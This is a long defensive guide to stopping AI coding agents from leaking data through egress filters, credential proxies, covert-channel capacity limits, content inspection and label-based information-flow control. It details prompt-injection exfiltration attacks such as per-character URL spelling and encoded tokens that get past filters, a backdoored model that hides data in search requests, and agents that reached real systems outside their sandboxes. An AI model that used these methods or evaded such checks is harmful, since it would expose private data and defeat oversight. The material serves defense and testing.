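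Credential injection protects the credential but not the data or functions it gives access to. A deceived agent can still send requests, and the proxy will add the real credential to any that satisfy its rules. Anthropic warns that an agent with broad permissions on an allowed service might use that service to trigger further network requests. OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face, where they opened a draft pull request that started an automated build, and the build contacted an outside server. The credential therefore needs narrow permissions even if the agent can't see it.

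Read-only access is one such limit. It works best when the service enforces it through the credential, because the service's own code determines which requests change data. A proxy that allows only GET relies on the request method, so it also blocks programs that use POST to read. But a read-only credential restricts only the company's account, so without the third step above, the agent could still write to GitHub with an outsider's token.

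Each agent should also have its own account, with access only to what the current task requires. In SC Media, Ziv Karliner, head of the agent security firm Pillar Security, recommends limiting credentials to one task and having them expire where possible. Many agents now work under the developer's account and inherit all its permissions. An account that could not create or change public repositories would have prevented the screenshot uploads that Glow Labs found.

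### What can still leak from the coding agent

The company can now add these controls to the four entries on its allowlist:

| Permitted destination | Control to add | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model service | Replace any key with the company's own and reject calls that request web tools | Anthropic receives everything the agent includes in its prompts |
| Issue 412 on GitHub | Remove all credentials, since the issue is public | GitHub can log any data added to the address |
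| npm's registry | Remove all credentials and allow only downloads | npm can log the requests, and outsiders can see public download counts |
| Node.js documentation | Remove all credentials and check redirects | The site's operator can log the requests |

The rule about web tools matters because Anthropic's servers can search the web and fetch pages during a model call. Malicious code in the virtual machine could try to make them fetch a page whose address contains private data. The servers would then send that data out from Anthropic's network, much as Microsoft's preview service did in EchoLeak. The allowlist entry for Anthropic already limits calls to one path, which excludes the file-upload service that Rehberger used.

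With these controls, the stranger can't receive the repository through an account at Anthropic, GitHub or npm. The main remaining recipients are the operators of the four services, and a stranger who wrote a bug report normally can't read their logs. The download counts are an exception, because malicious code could signal data through its choice of obscure packages to request, and an outsider could watch the counts change. This would be slow, and other people's downloads would interfere.

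A proxy that can see only hostnames gives much weaker protection. It can't tell the company's key from the stranger's in a call to Anthropic, and it can't stop the agent from publishing a package under the stranger's npm account. The company can fix the first problem without certificates by sending model calls unencrypted to a local proxy and taking `api.anthropic.com` off the general allowlist. It can fix the second by running an internal copy of the packages it needs and taking the public registry off the allowlist. That copy needs the precautions that OpenAI's Artifactory lacked.

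The bug fix itself can carry data out. The agent could hide part of the private code in a test file, and anyone could read it if the company later included that file in a public package. Pushing the change to GitHub may also start an automated build on a machine with open internet access before anyone has approved the code. The developer should review the change before pushing it, and the build machine should have its own egress filter.

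## How much data a permitted request can carry

Every request that a filter allows gives the receiving server some information, even if only that a request arrived. A defender can calculate the most data a request could carry and compare it with the size of the data the agent might leak. This maximum depends mainly on how many different requests the agent could have made.

The data a request can carry is measured in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and 128 bits identify one of the 2^128 possible access keys in our example. If an outsider can distinguish N possible actions by the agent, seeing which one it takes provides at most log2 N bits, and this maximum is called the channel's capacity. Here log2 N is the exponent to which 2 must be raised to give N.

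The calculations below assume the worst case, in which the outsider can read the log of every page involved, every request arrives, nothing interferes, and the agent follows an agreed code without mistakes. Malicious code in the sandbox can come close to this, but a deceived language model makes more errors.

### Capacity of each channel

In the table, a is the number of symbols in an alphabet, and k! is the number of ways to arrange k pages, or k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The formulas in the last six rows come from *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

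| Channel | What the outsider observes | Capacity in bits | What the 128-bit key needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text in an address or body | L characters that the agent chose | L × log2 a | One request |
| Looked-up name | A hostname of at most 253 characters | L × log2 a | One lookup |
| Presence | Whether a request arrives | 1 | 128 yes-or-no signals |
| Choice | Which of k fixed pages the agent requests | log2 k | 25 requests with 36 pages, 13 with 1,000 |
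| Count | How many requests arrive, out of k possible numbers | log2 k | 32 rounds with 16 possible numbers |
| Order | The sequence in which the agent requests k pages | log2 k! | One pass through 35 pages |
| Timing | Which of b time slots a request falls into | log2 b | 64 requests with 4 slots |
| Size | Which of b size ranges a transfer falls into | log2 b | 64 transfers with 4 ranges |

Free text can carry the most data because every extra character adds several bits. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, each character carries 6 bits, so the key fits into 22 characters. An address with 2,000 such characters carries 12,000 bits, so about 6,700 addresses could carry the whole ten-megabyte repository. A hostname has less room, but 200 characters at 5 bits each still carry 1,000 bits per lookup.

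An agent that can only choose among fixed pages can send far less data per request. With 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, each request carries log2 36, or 5.17 bits. Doubling the number of pages adds one bit per request.

One request can also carry data through several channels at once. If the agent requests one of 36 pages in one of four time slots, the outsider sees one of 144 combinations. Each request then carries 7.17 bits, so the key takes 18 requests, not the 25 that a defender would calculate from the choice of page alone.

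### Spelling out a secret with fixed pages

If a rule stops an agent from writing its own addresses, the agent can't put free text in a request and can only choose among addresses that already exist. Attackers have responded by supplying a separate address for each possible answer or character, which lets the agent leak data through that choice.

In 2024, ChatGPT opened only addresses that appeared in the prompt. In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, Schwartzman (2024) planted a list of six addresses, each standing for an age range, and had ChatGPT open the one that matched the user. That choice carries at most 2.6 bits. He then had ChatGPT send a postal code one digit at a time. ChatGPT wouldn't open the same address twice, which he attributed to caching, and it opened at most ten addresses per prompt. This limited him to ten characters per prompt,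 or 33 bits if they were all digits.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a similar attack in 2025 on a version of ChatGPT that refused to add anything to an address it was given. The attacker supplied one address for each letter and digit, and a hidden instruction to open the addresses that spelled out the data, one character at a time. Radware then used a separate address for each character in each position to preserve the order of the characters. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, nearly twelve weeks after Radware reported it.

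The method also works on secrets in source code. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, found in June 2025, that leaked secrets from private repositories through images. According to the vendor MintMCP, the attack assigned each character an image address on GitHub's own image proxy. GitHub closed this route completely by no longer displaying images in Copilot Chat.

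The site that made Claude spell out a user's name, employer and city offered 27 links on each page, so each request could carry about 4.75 bits. The blogger dyb estimates in *The Read-Only Lie* that the attack took about 30 requests and could have carried about 143 bits. The number of requests is a rough guess, but 27 would be enough to carry our access key.

OpenAI's exact-URL rule, which checks addresses against a public crawl, still allows this kind of choice because each address is harmless on its own. Johann Rehberger points out in Embrace The Red that anyone with a larger website probably already has 36 indexed pages, and that an attacker could expand the code to thousands of pages.

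### Repeat visits and order

Rehberger suggests two ways to make such attacks harder. The system could cache each response for a few minutes, so that a second request for the same page never reaches the site, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in one session. He expects some data to leak either way.

If an agent can visit each of 36 pages only once, it has 36 choices for its first request, 35 for its second, and so on. After n requests, an outsider who sees them in order has received up to log2(36 × 35 × … × (37 − n)) bits. This total passes 128 bits at the 30th request, compared with the 25th when repeat visits are allowed, so the attacker needs only five more requests under the rule.

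Hiding the order as well makes a much bigger difference. If the outsider can see which pages the agent visited but not in what order, the 36 pages carry at most one bit each, and the agent can't send the whole key in one session. But if the agent can repeat visits, the number of requests for each page also carries data, and about 160 requests would be enough to send the key.

The protection also weakens as the number of pages grows. With 1,000 pages and no repeats, the agent can send the key in 19 requests if the outsider can't see their order, compared with 13 if the outsider can. Radware's numbered addresses exploit the same weakness. An attacker with 900 addresses, one for each of 36 characters in each of 25 positions, can receive the key in 25 requests, in any order and without repeats.

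### Request caps and repeated sessions

Capping the number of requests reduces the leak in direct proportion. Ten requests, each for one of 36 pages, can carry 51.7 bits. That leaves 76 bits of the key unknown, far too many to guess, but it is enough to leak a short fact. A four-digit code takes 13.3 bits, a date of birth within the past century takes about 15, and whether the company uses a particular library takes one.

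The cap protects less when the attacker has more pages. Ten requests among 1,000 pages carry 99.7 bits, and among about 7,200 pages they carry the whole key. An incomplete leak can also be enough. With 99.7 bits known, about 340 million keys remain possible, which an ordinary computer could search if the attacker can check guesses offline. Guessing would be much harder if the attacker had to try each key on the company's service and the service limited failed attempts.

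A per-session cap also resets with each new session. At 51.7 bits per session, three sessions are enough to leak the whole key. In our example a developer starts each task, but if the company ran its agent automatically on every new issue, the stranger could start three sessions by posting three issues.

ZombieAgent stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory, so ChatGPT leaked data again whenever the user sent a message, even in a new chat. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by stopping ChatGPT from using memory after a connected app in the same chat, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and then a connected app.

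The company should therefore keep a running total of the bits that could have leaked from each secret, covering every session in which an agent could read it. It should replace the key well before the total reaches 128 bits, because a new key makes anything leaked about the old one useless. Source code can't be replaced this way, but copying the ten-megabyte repository at 51.7 bits per session would take about 1.5 million sessions.

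### Leaks from an agent's ordinary choices

An agent can also leak information without being instructed to send data, because the pages it chooses to read depend on what the user asked. Liang and colleagues call this a behavioral covert channel. In their example, a user asks why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The agent reads a medical page where an attacker has added an ordinary-looking "further reading" link to their own site. On that site, the agent chooses "Biological Mechanisms" over "Clinical Outcomes", and then "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis". Those two requests reveal much of what the agent is researching.

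The researchers used this question to compare six channels, with four possible topics in each test. The trigger rate is the share of trials in which any signal reached the site. Recovery accuracy is the share of those trials in which the signal identified the right topic.

| Channel | Trigger rate | Recovery accuracy | Requests per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.0 |
| Presence | 95.8% | 89.6% | 2.0 |
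| Count | 90.2% | 73.5% | 3.4 |
| Order | 94.1% | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| Size | 41.5% | 62.4% | 1.3 |
| Timing | 87.3% | 58.6% | 1.6 |

These results show roughly how much noise reduces capacity. A choice among four topics can carry at most 2 bits. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong topics, a choice that triggered would carry about 1.6 bits and a timing signal about 0.4. With 16 distinct topics, accuracy fell to 50%, and on the same assumption the choice would carry about 1 of the 4 bits the formula allows. A script given the page to request wouldn't make these errors, so a defender shouldn't rely on this noise when the threat is malicious code.

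The full attack, SNOOP, narrows the subject down over several pages and saves its progress between visits. The team tested it on four agents, including OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands, each run separately with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tasks were 500 questions from the Stack Exchange websites and 378 turns of conversation by 26 invented users.

On the Stack Exchange questions, SNOOP obtained a usable trail in 94% of trials, averaging about 6.5 tests per question. From those trails it reconstructed the question's main concepts with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of the attacker's guesses that were right, with recall, the share of the true concepts the attacker found. In a control on one agent, replacing its real choices with random ones reduced the score to 0.10, so the information came from the choices.

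The 94% comes from a test in which the researchers put their link on 2,600 pages that they already knew the agents would visit early in their searches. It does not estimate how often this would happen on the open web, where an attacker would first have to get a link onto a page that the victim's agent happens to read.

SNOOP also can't extract a random access key, since no topic is more relevant to one key than to another. For our coding agent, it could reveal what the private work is about, such as an unannounced feature or a library with an unfixed flaw. Agents that resist planted instructions to send out a specific secret may still leak this kind of information. In the same environment, such instructions succeeded in only 0.38% of trials.

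Liang and colleagues tested four existing defenses: marking outside text as untrusted, filtering tool inputs and outputs, checking that each action serves the user's task, and labeling confidential data to restrict where it can go. None lowered the F1 score by more than 0.03. The agent's requests contained no secret text and served the user's task, so little about them would trigger these defenses.

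### Choosing among the limits

Hiding the agent's choice from the outsider works better. Liang and colleagues propose Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval, which downloads every page linked from an outside page and lets the agent choose among the local copies. If the agent needs anything else, the system mixes that request with randomly selected ones and shuffles them.

Adding random requests reduced SNOOP's F1 score on the Stack Exchange questions from 0.89 to 0.39. The attacker still found 91% of the true concepts, but precision fell from 0.87 to 0.29. The system fetched 27.9 pages per question instead of 6.5, and used about 30% more tokens and time. An outsider who watches several sessions on the same subject could perhaps filter out some of the random requests, since the relevant pages would keep recurring. The published tests don't include an attacker who tries this.

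Downloading every link also works poorly against a site that generates new links on each page, as in the attack on Claude. Fetching all 27 links on the first page hides the first choice. To hide the third choice, the system would have to fetch 19,683 pages at that level alone.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode avoids this problem by browsing only cached pages. The next table compares this approach with the weaker limits for a single attacker. It counts only page choices and their order. "Hidden order" means the outsider learns only which pages the agent visited.

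| Limits | Most that can leak in one session | Sessions needed for the key |
|---|---|---|
| 36 pages, nothing else | No fixed maximum | 1 |
| 36 pages, no repeats | 138 bits | 1 |
| 36 pages, ten requests | 52 bits | 3 |
| 36 pages, no repeats, hidden order | 36 bits | 4 |
| 36 pages, ten requests, no repeats, hidden order | 28 bits | 5 |
| 1,000 pages, ten requests, no repeats, hidden order | 78 bits | 2 |
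| Stored pages only | 0 bits | The key can't leave this way |

A ban on repeat visits has few drawbacks but achieves little by itself. A cap of ten pages helps more, but it also blocks legitimate research that needs more than ten. Reducing the number of permitted pages from 1,000 to 36 only halves the capacity of each request, but it makes hiding the order of requests worthwhile. Together, these limits only delay the loss of a key by a few sessions, so defenders also need a running total of how much of each secret could have leaked and a plan for replacing it.

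For our coding agent, the company can remove most of these choices instead of just limiting them. It can copy the Node.js documentation into the virtual machine before the agent starts and remove the documentation site from the allowlist. The proxy can also accept only the exact addresses needed to read issue 412 and its comments, with no extra text. The agent could then signal to GitHub only by which of those addresses it requests, how often and when, and the stranger can't read GitHub's logs.

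Package downloads need more care because npm publishes download counts. In the worst case, with 1,000 packages that nobody else downloads, 19 downloads would be enough to carry the key. The company can close this channel by filling its internal copy of the registry before the agent starts. An internal copy that fetches packages on demand would leave the channel open, because the first request for each package would still reach npm and raise the public count.

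## Inspecting what passes and tracking where it came from

Some permitted requests have to contain text that the agent wrote, such as our coding agent's calls to its model or, if the company allowed it, a comment on the public issue. An allowlist can't detect private data in this text. Content inspection, which vendors often call data loss prevention (DLP), searches outbound data for secrets. Information-flow control instead labels data by origin and sensitivity, and blocks actions that would send it somewhere its labels don't allow.

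### Methods of content inspection

All of these methods need to read the request, so the proxy has to terminate TLS for encrypted traffic.

| Method | What else it needs | Likely false alarms | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A copy or fingerprint of each secret | Legitimate use of a key at its own service | Any change to the characters, or splitting the secret |
| Patterns | The usual format of a type of secret | Sample keys in documentation and tests | Re-encoding, splitting, or a secret with no fixed format |
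| Entropy threshold | A string long enough to measure | Commit IDs, checksums and compressed files | Short pieces, or a code made of ordinary words |
| Normalizing, then matching | The secret and a decoder for each expected encoding | The same as for exact match | An encoding with no decoder, or splitting the secret |
| Second model as judge | Usually a description of the task | Unusual but legitimate requests | Private data reworded or split to look routine |

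An exact-match filter would search each request for the 32 characters of our access key. A chance match is practically impossible, so an alarm nearly always means the request contains the key. But the filter misses the key if the agent reverses the characters or sends half of them in each of two requests. Source code is even harder to match, because an agent can rename every variable or describe an algorithm in plain English.

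Pattern matching can find keys that nobody has registered with the proxy, because many services issue keys with a recognisable prefix. But our key has no prefix and is 32 hexadecimal characters long, the same format as an MD5 checksum, so a pattern that caught the key would flag those checksums too.

An entropy filter looks for strings that seem random. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a string uses its characters. If each different character i makes up a share pᵢ of the string, the entropy in bits per character is H = −Σ pᵢ log2 pᵢ. In "password", the letter s makes up 2/8 of the string and six other letters make up 1/8 each:

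H = (2/8 × 2) + 6 × (1/8 × 3) = 2.75 bits per character

The random-looking string "f3a91c7e" has an entropy of 3 bits per character, barely higher than that of many ordinary words of the same length. Longer strings are easier to separate from words, and a random 32-character hexadecimal key typically scores about 3.6 out of a possible 4. However, Git commit IDs score about the same, and a coding agent handles them constantly.

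An entropy filter can catch a reversed key, which exact matching misses, because reversing a key doesn't change its entropy. An agent can evade the filter by splitting the key into short pieces. A four-character piece can't score above 2 bits per character, which is less than the word "password" scores. An agent could also use a code in which each of 2,048 ordinary words stands for 11 bits, and send the key as 12 words.

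A judge model might detect reworded source code, because it doesn't need a literal match, but it is unlikely to flag 12 ordinary words. It also reads text that an attacker may have influenced, and NVIDIA's red team routinely got past defenses that relied on a model's judgement.

### The Framing Gap

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested how the wording of an attack affects whether a model leaks a secret, and whether a filter can then catch the secret on its way out. They gave a fake access token to six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four small open-weight models from other developers) and asked each to summarise a web page. The models' instructions forbade sending the token anywhere except one trusted server. Each model could take one action, which the tools recorded but did not carry out. An attack counted as successful if the model leaked the token after reading a page containing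 the attack but not after reading a clean one.

GPT-4o did not leak the token in any of 200 trials of ten openly worded attacks. The researchers then wrote pages that presented the token as a routine technical field, such as a checksum, or made the attacker's server look like the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of these trials, and two of the eight versions worked every time. Five of the six models leaked far more often with the disguised wording. The sixth, a Mistral model, leaked in about a quarter of trials with either wording.

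Small changes in wording greatly affected an attack's success rate. Five rewordings of one successful attack had success rates from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have about a 96% chance that at least one worked. However, thirteen attacks that the researchers wrote from scratch failed in all 130 trials.

The percentages probably don't apply to current models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. ChatGPT itself leaked nothing in 48 trials with similar pages, although the researchers couldn't tell which of its protections was responsible. The results for outbound filters should stay relevant longer, because they depend on which encodings a model can produce, and newer models are unlikely to be worse at producing them.

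Rahman and Kim built one filter that looked for the exact token and another that removed separators and reversed several common encodings before looking for it. The table shows how often GPT-4o got the token past each filter. Hexadecimal and Base64 are standard ways to write data as text, and ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

| Form of the token | No filter | Exact match | Normalizing filter |
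|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| ROT13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The normalizing filter blocked every encoding it was built for. ROT13 got past it every time because the researchers had deliberately left out a ROT13 decoder. Adding one would block ROT13, but an attacker could choose another encoding. GPT-4o reliably produced five of the six encodings the researchers asked for.

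These tests didn't include secrets split across several requests. They also can't show how many false alarms a company would get, because the fake token never appeared in harmless text.

A judge model, GPT-4o mini, did better. It flagged all 80 pages with disguised attacks and none of the clean pages. It also flagged all 30 pages that asked for encodings the normalizing filter hadn't been built for. However, its prompt listed the kinds of behaviour to look for, so Rahman and Kim treat the result as an upper limit. The judge also read the incoming page, where the attacker's instructions were still visible. A judge at the proxy would see only the outgoing request, which may look like an ordinary summary with a checksum.

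### A backdoored model that hides data

With a backdoored model, there may be no planted instructions to detect. In Zhang and Pei's Back-Reveal attack, the agent encodes the stored user data in a form of Base64 and puts it in the address of a search request. It can run a real search at the same time, so the user still gets a useful answer.

The researchers tested two filtering products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, but only on the text that the attacker's server sent back. Replies written to draw out more information reached the model about 87% of the time with NeMo Guardrails and 81% with LLM Guard, even though they also had to pass software that ranks search results by relevance. Neither product inspected the outgoing requests, so these figures don't measure whether content inspection would have caught the stolen data.

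Zhang and Pei recommend, but did not test, several outbound controls, including an allowlist, limits on the entropy of text in addresses, and alarms for long opaque strings. A search for Base64 would probably catch this version of the attack, but whoever trains the model chooses the encoding and could have it use ordinary search words instead. An allowlist would block the attacker's server regardless of the encoding.

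### Following data with labels

Information-flow control records where data came from and gives anything derived from that data a matching label, so it doesn't have to recognise a secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies this idea to agents. Each FIDES label specifies who may read the data and whether its source is trusted.

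Suppose our coding agent reads the private repository and issue 412, then tries to post a summary of its work as a comment on the issue:

1. The company labels the data where it enters. Only employees may read the repository, and the company trusts its source. Anyone may read the issue, but its source is untrusted.
2. The system combines the labels of everything used to write the summary. Only people allowed to read all the inputs may read the result, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. The summary is therefore for employees only, and untrusted.
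3. Before the agent posts the comment, the system compares its recipients, R, with the permitted readers, S. It allows the action only if R ⊆ S, meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader. Anyone can read the comment, so the system blocks it.

The label would be the same if the agent had written the summary in ROT13 or reworded the code, because the inputs would be the same.

FIDES can also require that only trusted data influenced the decision to act. This stops harmful actions that don't leak anything, such as deleting files. For tools that send data out, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows an action that passes either this check or the check on recipients, so a user can deliberately share a private file with an outsider. But this assumes the model itself can be trusted. A backdoored model could send the file without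 reading any untrusted data, so a company worried about backdoors should always require the check on recipients.

### How CaMeL and FIDES limit label creep

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a language model used to produce its output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything the model has received. Once the agent reads the untrusted issue, everything it writes afterwards is labeled untrusted, and it may no longer be able to do its job. This spread of restrictive labels is called label creep.

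FIDES and CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) both limit label creep by using two models. One model plans the work without seeing untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Willison proposed this division in 2023, and the two systems add labels to it.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL works. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a value, such as a date, from an untrusted document, the quarantined model extracts it. The interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of every value and checks them against the company's policy before each tool call.

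FIDES plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data that would tighten the planner's label, FIDES stores the data and shows the planner only a variable name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing the contents, or have the quarantined model answer a question about them. The planner can also open the variable, but the planner then takes on the data's label and may lose access to some tools.

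### Security and task success

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the AgentDojo results for CaMeL, saying that it stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests found similar security but a much greater loss of task performance.

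*SecureClaw* (2026) compared a new defense, also called SecureClaw, with CaMeL by running an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models. The table puts these results beside Microsoft's tests of FIDES with GPT-4o, for which the last column gives the range across the four groups of tasks.

| Test | System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
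|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | Ordinary agent | 152 | 70–99% |
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES, policy checks off | 21 | 50–65% |
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES, policy checks on | 0 | 41–59% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| *SecureClaw* | SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 61% |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL, policy checks on | 0 in completed runs | 37.5% |

The Microsoft counts leave out cases that the researchers judged the benchmark had scored wrongly, including three for FIDES with its checks on. *SecureClaw* promotes a competing system and had to adapt CaMeL to the test. But Garby and colleagues also found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed, so the checks probably do reduce how many tasks it can complete.

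Some of this loss comes from counting every blocked action as a failure. A real product could ask the user instead, and many ordinary agents already ask before every important action. Kolluri and colleagues measured the share of tasks an agent finished without needing approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the figure was 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks every time and 50.1% for FIDES. It rose to 59.1% for Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planner about the labels and rules so it can avoid breaking the rules.

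Prudentia also blocked every attack, without needing any approvals, in tests on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites where attackers had planted instructions in issues and posts. These tasks were easy for it because an agent can upvote a post or add a comment the user dictated without reading the planted text. Our coding agent, however, has to read the issue to know what to fix.

For such tasks, Prudentia lets the user endorse untrusted data by reading it and marking it as trusted. Our developer could endorse issue 412 this way, but would need to see its raw text, because agents receive some text that GitHub hides from people.

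Endorsement can let an attack through if the user misses it. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can endorse data as part of its plan, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one in the same file, or a genuine bug report from a malicious one.

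### What the labels miss

FIDES's guarantee covers data an agent sends directly, but an outsider may still learn something from which tools the agent calls, in what order and when. Costa and colleagues chose this limit because preventing such leaks would practically mean banning any publicly visible action after the agent has read private data. The SNOOP attack leaks information in this way, through the choice of pages, and labelling confidential data did little to reduce the leak.

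Mistakes in the tracking software can leave other gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss a leak when a program changes a variable only if a condition on the secret is false. If the condition is true, the program skips the change and CaMeL never labels the variable, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was true. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that it doesn't track. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, so enough retries could reveal our whole 128-bit key.

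The company also has to get the labels and rules right. *SoK* (2026) notes that CaMeL assumes correct policies and a trustworthy request from the user. It adds that several individually permitted flows may still leak data in combination.

These systems can also use many more tokens than an undefended agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The version based on CaMeL added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used, and the one based on FIDES added 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history to the planner at every step.

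For a coding agent, the biggest problem is that labels can't follow data through arbitrary code. FIDES labels a tool's result according to everything the tool might have read. That works for a tool that reads one calendar, but a shell command might read any file in the virtual machine. The output of the agent's first test is therefore labeled untrusted and for employees only, even if the test printed only "passed". CaMeL is also hard to use for coding because its planner can't change the plan in response to what the tools return, and programmers normally decide what to try next by looking at the last error.

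Some newer trackers ask a language model to judge which data influenced an action. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes relaxing labels without compromising security as an open problem.

### What to add for the coding agent

With the company's narrow allowlist, neither method adds much protection against the stranger. Calls to the model are the only requests to an outside service that still carry free text, and the stranger can't read those.

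For these calls, exact matching is the more useful of the two. The proxy can search for the access key and any other secrets the company has registered, such as a database password left in the repository. If it found one, it would stop the secret from reaching Anthropic and warn the company. The proxy already holds any credentials it adds to requests, so this takes little extra work. Entropy and pattern checks should only write to a log, because model calls from a coding agent are full of commit IDs and checksums, which these checks can mistake for secrets.

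Information-flow control becomes more valuable if the company lets the agent write somewhere that outsiders can read, such as the public issue. The agent could describe private code there in plain English, which exact matching would miss. The company can apply information-flow control without CaMeL or FIDES by giving one label, untrusted and for employees only, to the whole virtual machine and everything that comes out of it. A posting tool outside the machine would then hold each comment until the developer approves it. This works if the tool has accurate information about who can read what it posts and the virtual machine has no other way to publish.

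The same label can also give the agent wider access to the web at the start of a task. A new virtual machine contains nothing private, so the agent can search freely for background on the bug. The company then copies in the repository, and the proxy switches to the narrow allowlist. Malicious instructions that the agent picks up while browsing may still affect its work, but they arrive before there is anything to steal. The proxy must not switch back until the company has deleted the machine.

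## Testing a filter and reading the published tests

A company has to test what its agent can actually reach, because a filter's settings show only what someone intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case where nobody had checked. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. In six, the prompt said that Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open and the models broke into real systems at three organisations.

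Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, knew about the open connection. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. OpenAI's agents had to exploit an unknown flaw to reach the internet, while Claude used an open path that one connection attempt from the right machine would probably have revealed. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped expose the problem sooner.

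Telling the models they were offline probably made things worse, because they mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. The rate of six runs in 141,006 doesn't apply to deployed agents, because these models were told to break into computers and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

### A test plan for the coding agent

Our company can run its tests in the same kind of virtual machine and behind the same proxy that the agent will use. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent in a similar way, and several of the precautions below come from problems they ran into.

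1. Plant a marked secret. This is a random string in the same format as the access key, but it unlocks nothing. The company puts it where the agent might find a real secret, such as a file in a dummy repository, and keeps all real credentials and code out of the machine. It uses a new string for each run, so that a late request from one run can't confuse the results of the next.

2. Set up a receiver. The company runs a server outside its own network, under a domain that it owns and has not put on the allowlist. The server stores every request in full. The company also runs the name server for that domain, so it can see lookups. The proxy's log is not enough, because it can't record traffic that went around the proxy.

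3. Show that the test can detect a leak. With the filter off, a script sends the marked secret to the receiver by each route. If nothing arrives, an empty log later on will prove nothing. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's tests, the agent never changed a protected file even without defenses, so its failure to change the file with defenses on was not evidence that they worked.

4. Turn the filter on and try every route again. A script should go first, because it always makes the attempt, while a model may decline for reasons that have nothing to do with the filter. The company can then give the agent a test issue that asks for the marked secret, since the agent may try something the script's author didn't think of.

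5. Search everything that arrived. The company should look for the marked secret in pieces and in common encodings as well as in its original form. In one of their studies, Singh and Srinivasa's detector found five encoded leaks, and they found three more when they decoded the stored requests themselves. Two of the three had made one defense look better than it was.

6. Do the permitted work. The agent should still be able to call its model, read the issue, download packages and run the project's tests.

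The next table lists the routes to try in step 4. For the redirect test, the company temporarily adds its own test address to the allowlist.

| Route | What to try | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted website | Request a page from the receiver through the proxy | The proxy refuses and the receiver logs nothing |
| Direct connection | Ignore the proxy and connect by hostname, by numeric address, on other ports and from a child process | No connection opens |
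| Name lookup | Look up a new name under the receiver's domain | The name server logs nothing |
| Redirect | Request a permitted address that redirects to the receiver | The first request succeeds and the second fails |
| Local addresses | Try the host, the office network and the addresses where cloud servers obtain credentials | Nothing answers |
| Other tools | Have the fetch tool and each tool server request a page from the receiver | The receiver logs nothing |
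| The provider's web tools | Make a model call that asks the provider to fetch a page from the receiver | The proxy rejects the call |
| Images and link previews | Have the agent include a harmless link and image address in its answer | The receiver logs no visit |
| A stranger's account | Call a permitted service with the key of a test account | The proxy removes the key and nothing appears in that account |
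| Failed start | Disable the sandbox or the proxy, then start a task | The task stops |

Direct connections need their own test because a check on tool calls doesn't cover them. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker that examines each action a coding agent requests. The broker stopped or held for review all but two of the attacks that went through it. But without an operating-system sandbox around the agent, all ten attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded, including one in which the agent opened its own network connections.

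Even a careful design can easily leave name lookups open. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes default deny for agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, but still lets the agents use the cluster's DNS service. A lookup can then carry data to an outsider if that service forwards queries for unlisted names, which a tester can check by seeing whether the lookup reaches the receiver's name server.

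### Checks each time the agent starts

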